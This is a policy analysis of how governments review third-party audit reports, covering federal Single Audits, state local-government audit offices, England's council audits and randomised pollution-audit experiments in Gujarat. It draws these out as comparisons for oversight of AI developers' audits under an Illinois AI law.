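A recipient needs an audit for any fiscal year in which it spends at least $1 million in federal awards. The threshold was $750,000 for fiscal years that began before October 2024, according to the Federal Audit Clearinghouse's *Is my organization required to conduct a Single Audit*. The other current rules are in Part 200 of Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which eCFR's *Audit Requirements* reproduces.

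Millbrook, an invented city, spent $4 million of federal grants in 2025. Like an AI developer, it chooses and pays its own auditor, usually a private accountant. However, it must ask each bidder for its latest peer review, in which other accountants examined the bidder's work, and it must consider the bidder's experience as well as price.

The auditor gives an opinion on Millbrook's accounts and then tests whether the city obeyed the conditions of its grants. She tests only the "major programs", which she picks according to their size and risk. Together these must cover at least 40% of the federal money the city spent, or 20% if its recent audits were clean. She also has a guide that AI auditors lack, the Compliance Supplement, which OMB publishes every year. It lists the most important requirements of the largest programs and suggests how to test them.

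One of Millbrook's major programs helps poor tenants with their rent. The auditor tests 40 of the 400 payments and finds that three, worth $9,000 in total, went to tenants who earned too much to qualify. If the other payments are similar, the city has misspent about $90,000. The auditor must report the error because the likely total is above $25,000. A fixed threshold gives the city less room to argue than the Illinois AI act's standard of "material" deviations.

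Her finding must identify the rule, what happened, its cause and effect, how common the problem is, and whether the previous audit also found it. Millbrook then writes a corrective action plan that names the person responsible, the remedy and the expected completion date. If the city disagrees with the finding, it must explain why in the plan.

The auditor delivers her report on 1 June 2026. Millbrook must file it within 30 days of receiving it or within nine months of the end of the fiscal year, whichever comes first, so the deadline is 1 July. The Illinois AI act has no equivalent of the nine-month limit. The city uploads the report, the plan and an update on earlier findings to the Federal Audit Clearinghouse, a public online archive. It also submits a form summarising the results, signed by a senior city official and the auditor.

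Software checks the form for missing or inconsistent entries, and the clearinghouse accepts the filing. At this point the government knows that Millbrook sent the right documents, but no official has judged whether the auditor did her work properly or whether the city should repay the $9,000.

### What happens after acceptance

Within six months of acceptance, by 1 January 2027, the agency that awarded the rent grant must issue a "management decision" stating whether it upholds the finding, why, and what Millbrook has to do. If a state government passed the federal money on to the city, the state makes the decision instead. The agency must also monitor how Millbrook fixes the problem, and next year's auditor must check whether Millbrook has described its progress honestly.

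Federal agencies also check the auditors' work. Each recipient that spends more than $50 million a year has a "cognizant" federal agency, which must obtain or conduct quality control reviews of selected audits. Some agencies have given this work to their inspectors general, who are internal watchdogs. Their staff do desk reviews of some reports and, in a quality control review, also examine the working papers, which the auditor must keep for at least three years and let federal agencies copy on request. An agency that finds poor work can ask the auditor to correct it, and must refer serious or repeated failures to the state bodies that license accountants. Many states also review the audits of their own local governments.

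| Step | Who is responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| File the report and corrective action plan | Recipient | 30 days after receiving the report or nine months after the fiscal year, whichever is earlier |
| Decide on the findings | Awarding agency, or the body that passed the money on | Six months after acceptance |
| Correct the problem | Recipient | Must begin by the time it receives the report |
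| Review the auditor's work | Cognizant agency, often through its inspector general | None; selected audits only |

Agencies don't always meet the six-month deadline, and GAO criticised several in 2017 for weak procedures to ensure timely decisions. Under the rules, a finding can also end without a decision. Millbrook may declare that a finding no longer warrants action if two years have passed since it filed the report, the agency isn't following up, and the agency never issued a decision.

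### The 2007 study of audit quality

Poor audits were a known problem almost from the start. In 1986, GAO reported that about a third of the government audits it had studied by private accountants did not satisfactorily meet professional standards. The worst failings were that the accountants did too little testing of internal controls and of compliance with the law.

Individual agencies kept finding bad audits after that, but they hadn't chosen the audits at random. OMB's controller told a House hearing in 2002 that he therefore couldn't tell how common the problem was. Federal inspectors general and three state auditors later measured it and published the results in the President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency's *Report on National Single Audit Sampling Project* (2007).

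The reviewers started with the 38,523 audits that the clearinghouse had accepted in the year to March 2004, leaving out recipients below the threshold of the time. They grouped these by size and drew a random sample from each group, 208 audits in all. They examined the working papers on up to three major programs in each audit and gave the auditor a chance to respond. They didn't review the audits of the recipients' general financial statements.

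| | Recipients spending $50 million or more | Other recipients | All recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits filed | 852 | 37,671 | 38,523 |
| Audits reviewed | 96 | 112 | 208 |
| Acceptable | 63.5% | 48.2% | 48.6% |
| Of limited reliability | 12.5% | 16.1% | 16.0% |
| Unacceptable | 24.0% | 35.7% | 35.5% |

Smaller recipients carry more weight in the percentages for all recipients because there are so many of them. The estimates for the three grades have margins of error of about five to eight percentage points at the 90% confidence level.

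Acceptable audits could still have minor faults, while audits of limited reliability needed further work before anyone could fully rely on them. In most of the unacceptable audits, the working papers didn't support the auditor's opinion on at least one major program. The clearinghouse had accepted every audit in the sample, so an agency that treated acceptance as a sign of quality would have been wrong about half the time.

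### What the auditors had done wrong

Most of the failures were gaps in the working papers. The President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency estimated that about 60% of audits lacked documentation of compliance tests for at least some of the rules that applied to the recipient. Some auditors replied that they had done the tests but not written them down. The reviewers conceded that this was possible, so the study may overstate how much work the auditors skipped, although an agency still can't rely on undocumented tests.

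In 16 of the 208 audits, the auditor made a rarer but more dangerous mistake by wrongly listing at least one program as having had a full audit. An official could have read an opinion on a grant that nobody had properly tested, and probably wouldn't have noticed this from the report alone.

In 50 of the audits, the reviewers also counted how many transactions auditors had tested to see whether recipients spent money on permitted costs. Auditors had tested fewer than ten transactions for 14 programs and 60 or more for 12 programs. If 5% of payments were faulty, a random sample of 60 would very probably include at least one faulty payment, but a random sample of nine would include none about 63% of the time (0.95^9 is about 0.63). A small sample can be enough for a small program, but for most programs the auditor hadn't recorded the total number of transactions. Neither the law nor the auditing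 standards set a minimum sample size.

The council blamed most of the faults at least partly on a lack of professional care. It also found that the guidance for auditors lacked practical examples and that many auditors didn't understand the special rules for grants. It recommended clearer standards and at least 16 to 24 hours of training before anyone could audit grants.

Penalties were another weakness. The rules suggested four sanctions for a bad audit, such as withholding grant money, but all four fell on the grant recipient, although the auditor had usually caused the problem. Agencies could try to bar an auditor from federal work, but some participants said agencies rarely did so because they expected such cases to be slow and expensive. The council suggested considering fines for auditors.

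### The case for the system

Acceptable audits covered 92.9% of the grant money in the study's sample, which is much higher than the percentage of audits that were acceptable, because large recipients get most of the money and tend to have better audits. The 92.9% figure is somewhat too high for the country as a whole, since the reviewers sampled 11% of the large audits and only 0.3% of the others. Weighting each group by the money it spent gives about 87%. This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on a few huge recipients, but it suggests that acceptable audits covered most federal grant money. It doesn't show that recipients spent the money properly, since even a good auditor tests only some programs and some payments.

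A federal agency that wants to look more closely than the single audit does must first check the clearinghouse for recent audits and use them as far as they meet its needs. If they are not enough, it can build on them with its own audit, at its own expense. This spares recipients repeated visits about the same records and lets agencies save their staff for the cases that worry them.

The audits also find many problems. GAO's *Single Audits* (2024) counted 44,104 findings on grants that recipients had received directly from federal agencies between 2017 and 2021. Only 16% of these had also appeared in the two previous audits. Recipients evidently didn't ignore most of their problems, but they may not have fixed all of the other 84%, because some of those were too new to have appeared in the earlier audits.

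### Findings that come back every year

GAO counted 3,314 severe findings that were in at least their third year. It classed a finding as severe if it had led the auditor to qualify her opinion on compliance or to report a material weakness in the recipient's controls. These findings were 7.5% of the total, but the programs they concerned had spent $1.17 trillion, about a sixth of all direct grant money in the period. Recipients hadn't necessarily misspent this money, because the figure includes all of a program's spending if it has even one such finding, even when the underlying problem affects a small part of that spending.

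GAO also traced 213 unresolved findings in the 2021 audits back to 2015 or earlier. At 83 recipients, every finding in 2021 was at least six years old. One recipient had broken the conditions of two grants in 2015. By 2021 it still hadn't fixed the problem, and its auditor had downgraded its opinion from clean to qualified or worse and reported a material weakness. The recipient received money from both programs throughout, including extra pandemic relief from one.

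The follow-up failed more than the auditing did. Year after year, the auditors reported the problem, the recipient had to file a plan, and the agency had a duty to act. Agencies hesitate perhaps because the most obvious penalty, cutting off the grant, would often hurt the people the grant was meant to help. GAO did not investigate the causes in that report.

It did build a statistical model of which findings from 2019 reappeared in 2020. The factors that helped predict whether a finding would return included its history, the share of the recipient's federal money it affected, the auditor's opinion on the recipient's accounts, and which cognizant agency oversaw the recipient. Perhaps some agencies press recipients harder to fix problems, though agencies also oversee different kinds of recipients.

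### Missing filings and faulty data

The clearinghouse can't identify every recipient that should have filed a report and didn't. For example, a charity that spends $600,000 from each of two federal departments is above the threshold, but neither department can tell from its own records. None of the five agencies that GAO interviewed had a way to catch such cases. Most relied on their own grant databases and didn't compare them with those of other agencies. An AI regulator should find it easier to identify missing reports because so few companies would have to file, though it may still need companies' revenue or computing records to know which ones must.

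GAO judged the data in the clearinghouse generally reliable, with error rates mostly below 5%. Some of the errors could nonetheless hide a report from the officials who need it:

- Between 2016 and 2021, 5,780 entries had a program number in the wrong format. They involved about $21.9 billion of spending.
- In 119 audits, recipients had labelled about $150 million of apparent coronavirus relief with numbers that matched no federal program.
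- Each year, the summary table showed between 74 and 123 audits as having only clean opinions on compliance, while the table of findings showed otherwise.
- One filing recorded $607,000 of spending as $607.

Some of these errors were badly formatted program numbers, which the Census Bureau's software used to catch. The Bureau, which ran the clearinghouse until October 2023, dropped the check in 2019 for lack of resources, and the errors increased. Officials also struggled to search the archive. A recipient could file under a slightly different name each year, and search results weren't sorted by program, so an official might have to read hundreds of pages to find the few that concerned her own grants.

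The General Services Administration, which now runs the clearinghouse, has made some improvements. According to the update on GAO's website, the agency introduced a process for correcting errors in September 2025 and has since built draft analytics and a dashboard for tracking audits. It has also warned that staff cuts will significantly delay other improvements.

### The study that never came back

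The federal rules used to call for a new quality study every six years, or at another interval that OMB chose. By 2024, seventeen years after the first study, OMB had not started another. Its staff told GAO that pandemic spending and recent changes to the rules could distort the results. That is a fair reason to delay a study in a particular year, but it doesn't explain the full seventeen-year gap.

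The best recent figure comes from the profession's own body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which reported that 32% of the single audits it examined in its 2022 peer reviews did not meet professional standards in all material respects. Peer reviewers use different methods and grades from those of the 2007 study, so the two figures can't be used to tell whether audits have improved. Still, a failure rate near one in three suggests that substandard audits remain common.

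Congress made the quality study compulsory in the *Financial Management Risk Reduction Act* (2024). One or more agencies must complete it by 23 December 2027 and repeat it every six years. By 23 December 2026, OMB must also send Congress its first list of recipients that failed to have a required audit. The government must have tools and a strategy for finding risks in the clearinghouse data by the same date. By the end of 2028, GAO must evaluate how agencies respond to repeat findings, among other things. The act authorises no additional money for this work. As of February 2026, OMB had not told GAO which agency would lead the quality study.

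Other changes to the grant rules are on hold. OMB and 41 other agencies proposed a rewrite in May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Pease Bell's *OMB's 2026 Single Audit and Uniform Guidance Overhaul* notes that the proposal would keep the $1 million audit threshold. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that Congress then blocked OMB from finishing the rewrite until at least 11 December.

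### What the archive makes possible

An audit report can be useful later even if no official reads it when it arrives. The 2007 reviewers could draw a random sample only because the clearinghouse had a list of every audit it had accepted. GAO could find problems that had lasted since 2015 because the old reports were still available and auditors number their findings, citing the previous year's number when a finding recurs. In a later study, GAO used the archive to identify common weaknesses in how recipients oversee the organisations to which they pass federal money.

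Auditors also download the whole database to look for trends, and one inspector general's office built software to extract findings from the reports. ProcurementExpress' *Findings Citing § 200.501*, a page on a private website, lists 1,798 findings that cite one section of the rules. A city that receives an unfamiliar grant could use such a list to see what mistakes others made.

These uses depend heavily on the common form, the numbered findings and public access to the reports. Illinois prescribes the contents of an AI audit report but no form or numbering for its findings, so a researcher checking whether a developer had fixed last year's problem would have to compare this year's report with last year's by hand. With only a handful of AI reports a year, that would be tedious but possible, unless the developer had redacted the finding from either report.

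## Local government audits filed with state offices

Many American states require their towns, counties and school districts to have their accounts audited and to send the report to a state office. State law governs these audits, unlike the federal Single Audit, so each legislature has decided what the office does with the reports. Illinois's rules for local audits are much stricter than its AI law, which only has the state receive the reports.

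### Illinois: the Comptroller must reject bad audits

The Illinois Comptroller, the state's chief fiscal officer, collects more than 9,200 local financial reports a year, according to the Village of Chatham's *Financial Audit*. Many are not audits, because the smallest local bodies can file a simpler form in most years.

Justia's *Governmental Account Audit Act* (2025) contains the rules for special districts, such as those that run parks or fire stations. A district with revenue of at least $850,000 must file an audit within 180 days of the end of its fiscal year. If the report doesn't meet the act's requirements, the Comptroller must reject it and return it for correction. The district must let the Comptroller see the auditor's working papers on request. The Comptroller must post each report online within 45 days and publish a list of the districts that haven't complied.

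An Illinois fire district's audit therefore gets more compulsory scrutiny than a frontier developer's will, since the state's AI act requires no review.

*Audit Report*, a presentation Shiliga gave as the Comptroller's director of local government, describes a checklist review. Staff confirm that the auditor has an Illinois licence and that the report contains the required parts, such as the auditor's opinion and the pension figures. They also look for problems the auditor reported, including weak controls, missing records and possible fraud. When the office asks for corrective action, the local body has 60 days to send a plan that covers every finding, and the office posts the correspondence online beside the audit. A trained clerk could do most of this desk review, and it would rarely catch an auditor who wrote a tidy report without doing the tests.

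The late fees are small, starting at $5 a day and reaching $20 a day after six weeks. A district that files a year late owes at most $6,850, and the Comptroller may reduce that. The stronger threat is that the Comptroller can commission the missing audit and bill the district for it.

### Colorado: an uncorrected report counts as no report

Colorado's state auditor must examine every local audit for compliance with the state's audit law. If a report does not comply, according to FindLaw's *Duties of state auditor*, the state auditor sends a statement of deficiencies to both the local government and the accountant who did the audit. They have 90 days to correct the report, or until 12 months after the end of the fiscal year if that is later. If they miss this deadline, the state treats the report as unfiled.

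This prevents a local government from meeting its deadline by filing something worthless, which a receipt-only rule would allow. If a local government doesn't file, the text that Counsel Stack reproduces requires the state auditor either to order an audit at the local government's expense or to authorise the county treasurer to withhold its tax money until it files.

If the examiner finds signs that somebody broke the law, the state auditor investigates as far as necessary and consults the attorney general. If the investigation supports the suspicion, the state auditor certifies the facts to the district attorney, who must start proceedings. The Illinois AI act leaves each of those steps to the attorney general's discretion.

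Colorado reviews local government audits with a small staff. The Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) counts nearly 5,400 audits and applications for exemption reviewed in the year. The office has 83 staff and a budget of about $14.5 million, and local government reviews took 8% of its project hours. If everyone worked equal hours on projects, that would be the work of six or seven people, or a little over two hours per filing. Exemption applications presumably take less time than that, and audits more.

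In two or three hours, a reviewer can notice a missing statement or a worrying opinion but can't repeat the auditor's tests. The office also uses the reports to produce financial indicators for all 178 school districts and thousands of special districts, so that other state departments can see which ones are running into difficulty.

In *Deadlines for mandatory audits in 2026*, a notice from the general counsel of Colorado's municipal league, Sheesley (2026) reported that about 25 municipalities had not filed their audits for 2024 as of February. Colorado has around 270 municipalities, so nearly one in ten was at least four months late despite the threat to its tax revenue.

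### Louisiana: checking the auditor first

In Louisiana, a local body must hire a firm from the Legislative Auditor's approved list and submit the engagement agreement within 60 days of the end of its fiscal year, according to the Louisiana Legislative Auditor's *Due date of reports and consequences of a late report*. The state therefore finds out early if a town has no auditor, instead of months later when the report fails to arrive.

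When the Louisiana Legislative Auditor receives a report, staff first check that it is the right document. A reviewer then gives it an expedited or more thorough review, depending partly on what the accountant disclosed when submitting it. The office expects accountants to answer questions within five working days, and won't finalise a report that omits a known fraud or leaves an allegation unanswered. The smallest bodies send sworn statements instead of audits. *What happens after the Legislative Auditor receives my agency's report* explains that these get a more cursory review because less public money is involved.

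Sorting reports by risk lets the office focus on the riskier ones. But the sorting relies partly on what the accountant chose to disclose, so an accountant who is careless or too deferential to the client may also get the lighter review.

In 2024, about 280 firms carried out 4,035 audits and other engagements for local bodies. The Louisiana Legislative Auditor's *2025 Annual Report & Act 461 Report* (2025) puts the office's staff at about 255, but most of them do other work, such as auditing state agencies and investigating fraud.

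A local body that misses its deadline without an extension goes on a public list, and state agencies may not pay it any state money until it files. A bad finding in a report filed on time has less certain consequences. The Current's *Get caught up what happens after LCG's red flag audit*, about a disputed audit of Lafayette's local government, describes the state's review as "a formality" to check the report's form. The report then went to the governor and the attorney general, who could choose whether to act on it. The state's director of local government services said that any unresolved findings would simply appear again the following year.

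### North Carolina: no acceptance, no fee

North Carolina puts pressure on the auditor as well as the town. The Local Government Commission, a state body that supervises local finances, must approve the audit contract before the work starts and the bill after it is done. Under the statute, as published on FindLaw, the commission's secretary must determine that the audit and the report "substantially conform" to the law before approving the bill. A town cannot legally pay its auditor without this approval. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer's *Instructions for Submitting Audit Invoices* (2025) shows that the rule still applied in August 2025.

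The auditor can get some of the money earlier, because Justia's *Audit Billings* lets the secretary approve interim bills of up to 75% of the previous year's audit cost, or a different amount where that would be fairer. If the audit costs $20,000 in both years, the firm normally waits for its last $5,000 until the state is satisfied. The sum is modest, but the delay affects the auditor, who can fix a poor report. The federal grant system and Illinois's AI law instead penalise the audited organisation, even when the auditor did the bad work.

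In addition to delaying a poor auditor's fee, the state may send the results of its review to the board that licenses accountants, according to the North Carolina Department of State Treasurer's *Contract to Audit Accounts* (2024). If the elected state auditor has investigated a local government and reported findings, the commission can also require that government to choose its next auditor from a list of three and have the auditor report to the commission too. This arrangement can last up to three years. It is a limited version of the public assignment that California's experts recommended for AI auditors, and it applies only to local governments that have already given cause for concern.

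The commission posts reports only after staff have looked at them, which can take several weeks. However, the North Carolina Department of State Treasurer's *Annual Audit Reports Submitted to the Local Government Commission* warns that a report's appearance on the list doesn't imply that anyone approved its contents. Readers who know that the state approved the auditor's bill might easily assume that it approved the report too.

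The staff who do this work also help towns borrow money and monitor their debts. The State of North Carolina's job advertisement *Deputy Director for Operations* lists 47 full-time positions in the division and over 1,400 local governments. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer's *State and Local Government Finance Division Career Opportunities* gives a figure of over 1,100 local governments and public authorities. On either count, North Carolina has far more staff per local body than Colorado, but these figures don't show how much of their time the staff spend on audits.

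Staff use the audited accounts to list local governments that have weak finances or poor internal controls, along with those that haven't filed. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer's *Unit Assistance List* (2025) describes the legal effects of being listed. The town or county manager must take at least six hours of training, and the local government needs the commission's approval for many financing contracts starting at $50,000, instead of the usual $500,000. An audit finding can therefore subject a town to new requirements without a lawsuit.

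| | Illinois | Colorado | Louisiana | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly volume | More than 9,200 financial reports, not all audits | Nearly 5,400 audits and exemption applications | 4,035 audits and other engagements | Audits from more than 1,100 local bodies |
| State's role before the audit | None in the special-district law | None in the rules above | Approves firms, receives the agreement | Approves the contract |
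| Check of the report | Checklist | Compliance with the audit law | Expedited or thorough, by risk | Conformity with the law and the contract |
| If the report is deficient | Rejection | Counts as unfiled unless corrected | Accountant must resolve it before release | State withholds approval of the bill |
| If the report is late | Daily fees, or an audit at local expense | Tax money held back, or an audit at local expense | No state payments | Part of the sales tax held back |

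### Why the four states are hard to compare

These figures can't be used to rank the states by audit results or to credit the differences to their review rules. Colorado's total includes exemption applications, and Louisiana's includes engagements that are less demanding than an audit. The states also differ in how many tiny districts they have and in how small a body must be to be exempt from an audit. A state could reduce its number of late audits just by exempting more places, and Colorado has recently raised its exemption threshold from $750,000 to $1 million.

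Comparing these state offices with AI regulators takes even more care, because the state offices have advantages unrelated to how well they read reports. Local governments depend on money that passes through the state or county, so the state can withhold some of it without going to court, and North Carolina can take over a town's finances altogether. No state controls a frontier developer's revenue in this way. Local government auditors are also licensed accountants applying rules that their profession settled long ago, so a reviewer with a checklist can do something useful in two hours. Auditors of frontier models have no such settled rules yet. However, the AI offices will have only a handful of reports to read each year.

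### Littleton and Rowland

Even the strictest of these systems can fail for years when no report arrives. Littleton, a North Carolina town of about 550 people, should have filed its 2021 audit by October of that year. Its auditor had left, and the town then lost its long-serving finance officer. An accountant brought in later found transactions missing from the books and accounts that didn't match the utility billing system. Yet the town was responsible for $15 million in state appropriations and $8 million in grants, according to Carolina Journal's *State flags Littleton over audit delays, financial concerns*.

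The state knew the audit was missing, because it publishes every town's filing status and updates it daily, but it was slow to do anything effective. Town officials first appeared before the commission in April 2026, four and a half years after the deadline. They had missed a hearing the previous September, which the mayor said she hadn't known about. Carolina Public Press (2026) reported that the commission now threatened to take over the town unless it finished the 2021 audit within days. The town filed it about a month later, and the mayor thanked the commission for the push, according to Carolina Journal's *Littleton officials report progress on financial oversight*. The new auditor had already said in April that the work was nearly done, so the threat may only have sped it up. *NC to withhold struggling town's sales tax distribution* (Thomas, 2026) reported that the town, with four more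 audits still missing, lost an appeal that September against the decision to withhold its sales tax.

Withholding the auditor's fee doesn't help when a town files no audit, because there is no report to reject and no bill to hold up. In 2023, North Carolina added a separate penalty for missing audits. Under the timetable in the North Carolina Department of State Treasurer's *Late Audits as of April 1, 2026* (2026), a town gets a formal notice nine months after its fiscal year ends, printed on yellow paper and sent in a yellow envelope to make it more likely to be opened. After twelve months, the town can lose part of its sales tax revenue.

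The amount withheld is small. The commission can hold back up to 150% of the cost of a town's last completed audit, and it returns the money once the town files. For Spring Lake, that was $37,500 out of an expected $1.76 million, or about 2%, according to CityView's *State sanctions Spring Lake government for late audits*. Basing the penalty on the price of an audit is sensible because a town then can't save money by skipping one. But the penalty doesn't help a town that can't find an accountant, and it leaves that town with less money.

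State reviewers can act on a town's problems once they have a report, as they did in Rowland, a town of about 900 people in the same state. When Rowland caught up on its overdue audits, the commission's staff learned that its water and sewer system had lost money for four years and that it had more than $150,000 in unpaid bills. It had also spent grant money on payroll, which the grants didn't allow. The auditor doubted that the town could keep operating. In September 2026, the commission called in the mayor, demanded a corrective action plan and warned that it could take control of the town's finances the following month, according to WHQR's *State could take over finances in troubled Robeson County town with overdue bills* (2026). The commission took similar action over Ronda, whose late audits had also revealed serious trouble and which was considering a vote to dissolve itself.

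The auditor found Rowland's problems, and the state's review led to a meeting at which the mayor had to answer for them. Without that review, the auditor's warning could have gone unread. Because of the delay, several of the years of losses were over before state officials could read about them. WHQR also reports one commissioner's complaint that some of the smallest towns can't afford an audit. The commission's staff are now testing a cheaper kind of review for them.

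### What state reviews reveal about auditors

State reviewers have graded the work of hundreds of auditors, and researchers have used the grades to study what makes an audit good. Audit quality is otherwise very hard to observe, because most audits end in a clean opinion whether or not the auditor was careful.

Deis and Giroux (1992), in *Determinants of Audit Quality in the Public Sector*, used the Texas Education Agency's quality control reviews of school district audits. They found that audit quality tended to fall the longer an auditor had served the same district, and to rise with the number of school district clients the firm had. Critics of long relationships between AI developers and their evaluators would expect the first result. The second has at least two possible explanations, since a firm with many clients depends less on any one of them and has more practice.

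O'Keefe, King and Gaver (1994) studied California school districts in *Audit Fees, Industry Specialization, and Compliance with GAAS Reporting Standards*. (GAAS stands for generally accepted auditing standards.) They measured audit quality by the number of reporting standards violations that the state found in its desk reviews. Auditors who specialised in school districts committed fewer violations.

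Both studies have limits. California's reviewers graded the report, so an auditor could score well after doing very little testing. Specialists may also have known better what reviewers looked for. In Texas, districts weren't randomly assigned to old and new auditors, and a badly run district may have been happy to keep an undemanding one. Most importantly, both states reviewed audits throughout, so neither study can show how much worse the audits would have been without review. If specialisation does help, it will be hard to develop in AI, where an auditor can have only a few frontier developers as clients in a whole career.

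### England after the Audit Commission

The government abolished England's central office for council audits, the Audit Commission, at the end of March 2015. The Commission, a national public body, had appointed the councils' auditors, set their fees and monitored their work. Several organisations took over its duties. A company owned by the councils' association came to appoint most of the auditors, the National Audit Office wrote the code of practice, and regulators of the accounting profession checked quality.

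Audit delays grew gradually. By 2019, before the pandemic, about 40% of audits missed the deadline. For the 2022–23 accounts, auditors finished on time at only 5 of 467 local bodies. Including earlier years, 918 audit opinions were overdue in September 2023. Councils were setting budgets and borrowing based on unaudited figures, in some cases for several years in a row.

It is hard to say how much of the backlog came from abolishing the Commission. Sir Tony Redmond, who reviewed the system for the government in 2020, found that no single body was responsible for making it work and recommended creating one. He also thought the fees were too low. Too few accountants wanted the work, and each audit took longer because regulators had become more demanding after scandals at private companies. The Commission had itself been driving fees down before it closed. If it had survived, it would have faced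 most of these problems, although it could have seen the backlog building and moved auditors or money to deal with it.

The government cleared the backlog by setting final dates. Councils had to publish their accounts for all years up to 2022–23 by 13 December 2024, whether or not the auditor had finished. Auditors who hadn't finished issued hundreds of disclaimers. This removed the overdue reports from the statistics, but many councils effectively went unaudited for those years. Auditors then had to rebuild their assurance over several years, because the next year's opening balances came from unaudited accounts.

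In December 2024, the government proposed a Local Audit Office to bring the divided duties back together, including appointing auditors and overseeing quality. It introduced the legislation in July 2025, ten years after the Commission closed.

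## Evidence on what review changes

The studies of school district audits in Texas and California couldn't compare reviewed audits with unreviewed ones. The study closest to a proper test took place in Gujarat, in western India, where researchers changed the rules for pollution audits at half of a group of factories. Studies of American securities regulators compare busy periods with quiet ones, or auditors that inspectors can visit with auditors they can't. Two technology cases, Facebook's privacy assessments and New York City's audits of hiring software, have no comparison group, but they show how an audit can fail even when a company commissions it on time. In each case it matters whether missing review, a weak standard or an auditor's conflict of interest caused the problem, because the remedies differ.

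### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures what the plant releases into the air and water, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The written rules were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed a false report. A plant that filed nothing risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

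Yet Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed the reports were unreliable. Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently made up their readings. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and its review of them was "mostly pro forma", which in practice was close to receipt-only filing. Industry asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator didn't follow them up, but lost.

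The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
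- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat checks.

For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the repeat readings. They then averaged the results, so an auditor who matched every repeat reading would score zero. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

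Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reported readings with the plants' actual pollution.

| | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, old system | About 85% | 56% |
| Readings within the legal limit, new system | About 67% | About 62% |
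| Particulate readings just under the limit, old system | 73% | 19% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, new system | 39% | 14% |

The last two rows cover airborne particles, and "just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported readings in this range for most plants, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously low. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, but the repeat checks found that 59% did.

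The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from choosing better auditors.

The researchers also measured emissions at plants in both groups about six months after the last audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mainly because the dirtiest plants had put less into the water. The difference is partly due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

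The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because of how the regulator punished offenders. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases for readings up to one and a half times the limit, so plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

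Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the new system at roughly $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

### What the experiment can't separate

The researchers introduced the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. An auditor who was paid more could still invent the readings. Repeat checks would help less if plants could keep hiring auditors known for leniency, and an assigned auditor might still skip measurements if the fee didn't cover them.

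Two findings suggest how separate parts of the new system affected reporting. The pollution levels that auditors reported under it jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their pay. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system if a college had recently rechecked one of their readings. But the researchers did not randomise either comparison, so something else could explain the results.

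The experiment also didn't vary how carefully officials read the reports, so a filing office can't use it to judge whether a desk review would have improved anything. Engineering colleges repeated the measurements, and after the first year the regulator received only a summary of auditors' accuracy, without the details it needed to penalise a particular plant. The experiment is therefore evidence for re-performance combined with independent auditors.

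Gujarat's pollution limits were numerical and clear, so vague standards weren't the main cause of the false reports. The old system combined a severe conflict of interest with almost no review, and the experiment addressed both together. But honest reports might have changed nothing if the regulator had never punished anyone, because a plant had reason to clean up only if a bad report could lead to a penalty.

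### Twice as many inspections

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by the same researchers that doubled the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen plants in Gujarat. According to Duflo and colleagues' 2014 working paper on the experiment, these plants obeyed the pollution limits only slightly more often than the others. They were, however, more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for a violation, which are the measures an agency would usually report.

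Duflo and colleagues suspect that the extra inspections went to the wrong places. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Using simulations from a statistical model, the researchers estimated that inspections chosen by officials reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, but this result depends on the model being right. The regulator also knew little about how much each plant polluted, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

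Given these findings, officials can also use reliable audits to decide where to investigate. The findings are also a reason not to judge an office by how many reports it has reviewed. An AI regulator will oversee so few developers that it will hardly need to choose between them, but it will have to decide which models to retest and which audit findings to pursue.

### Busy reviewers at the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does a large amount of desk review. Its staff read listed companies' annual reports, look for missing or doubtful information, and send comment letters with questions and requests for changes. By law, they must review each company at least once every three years.

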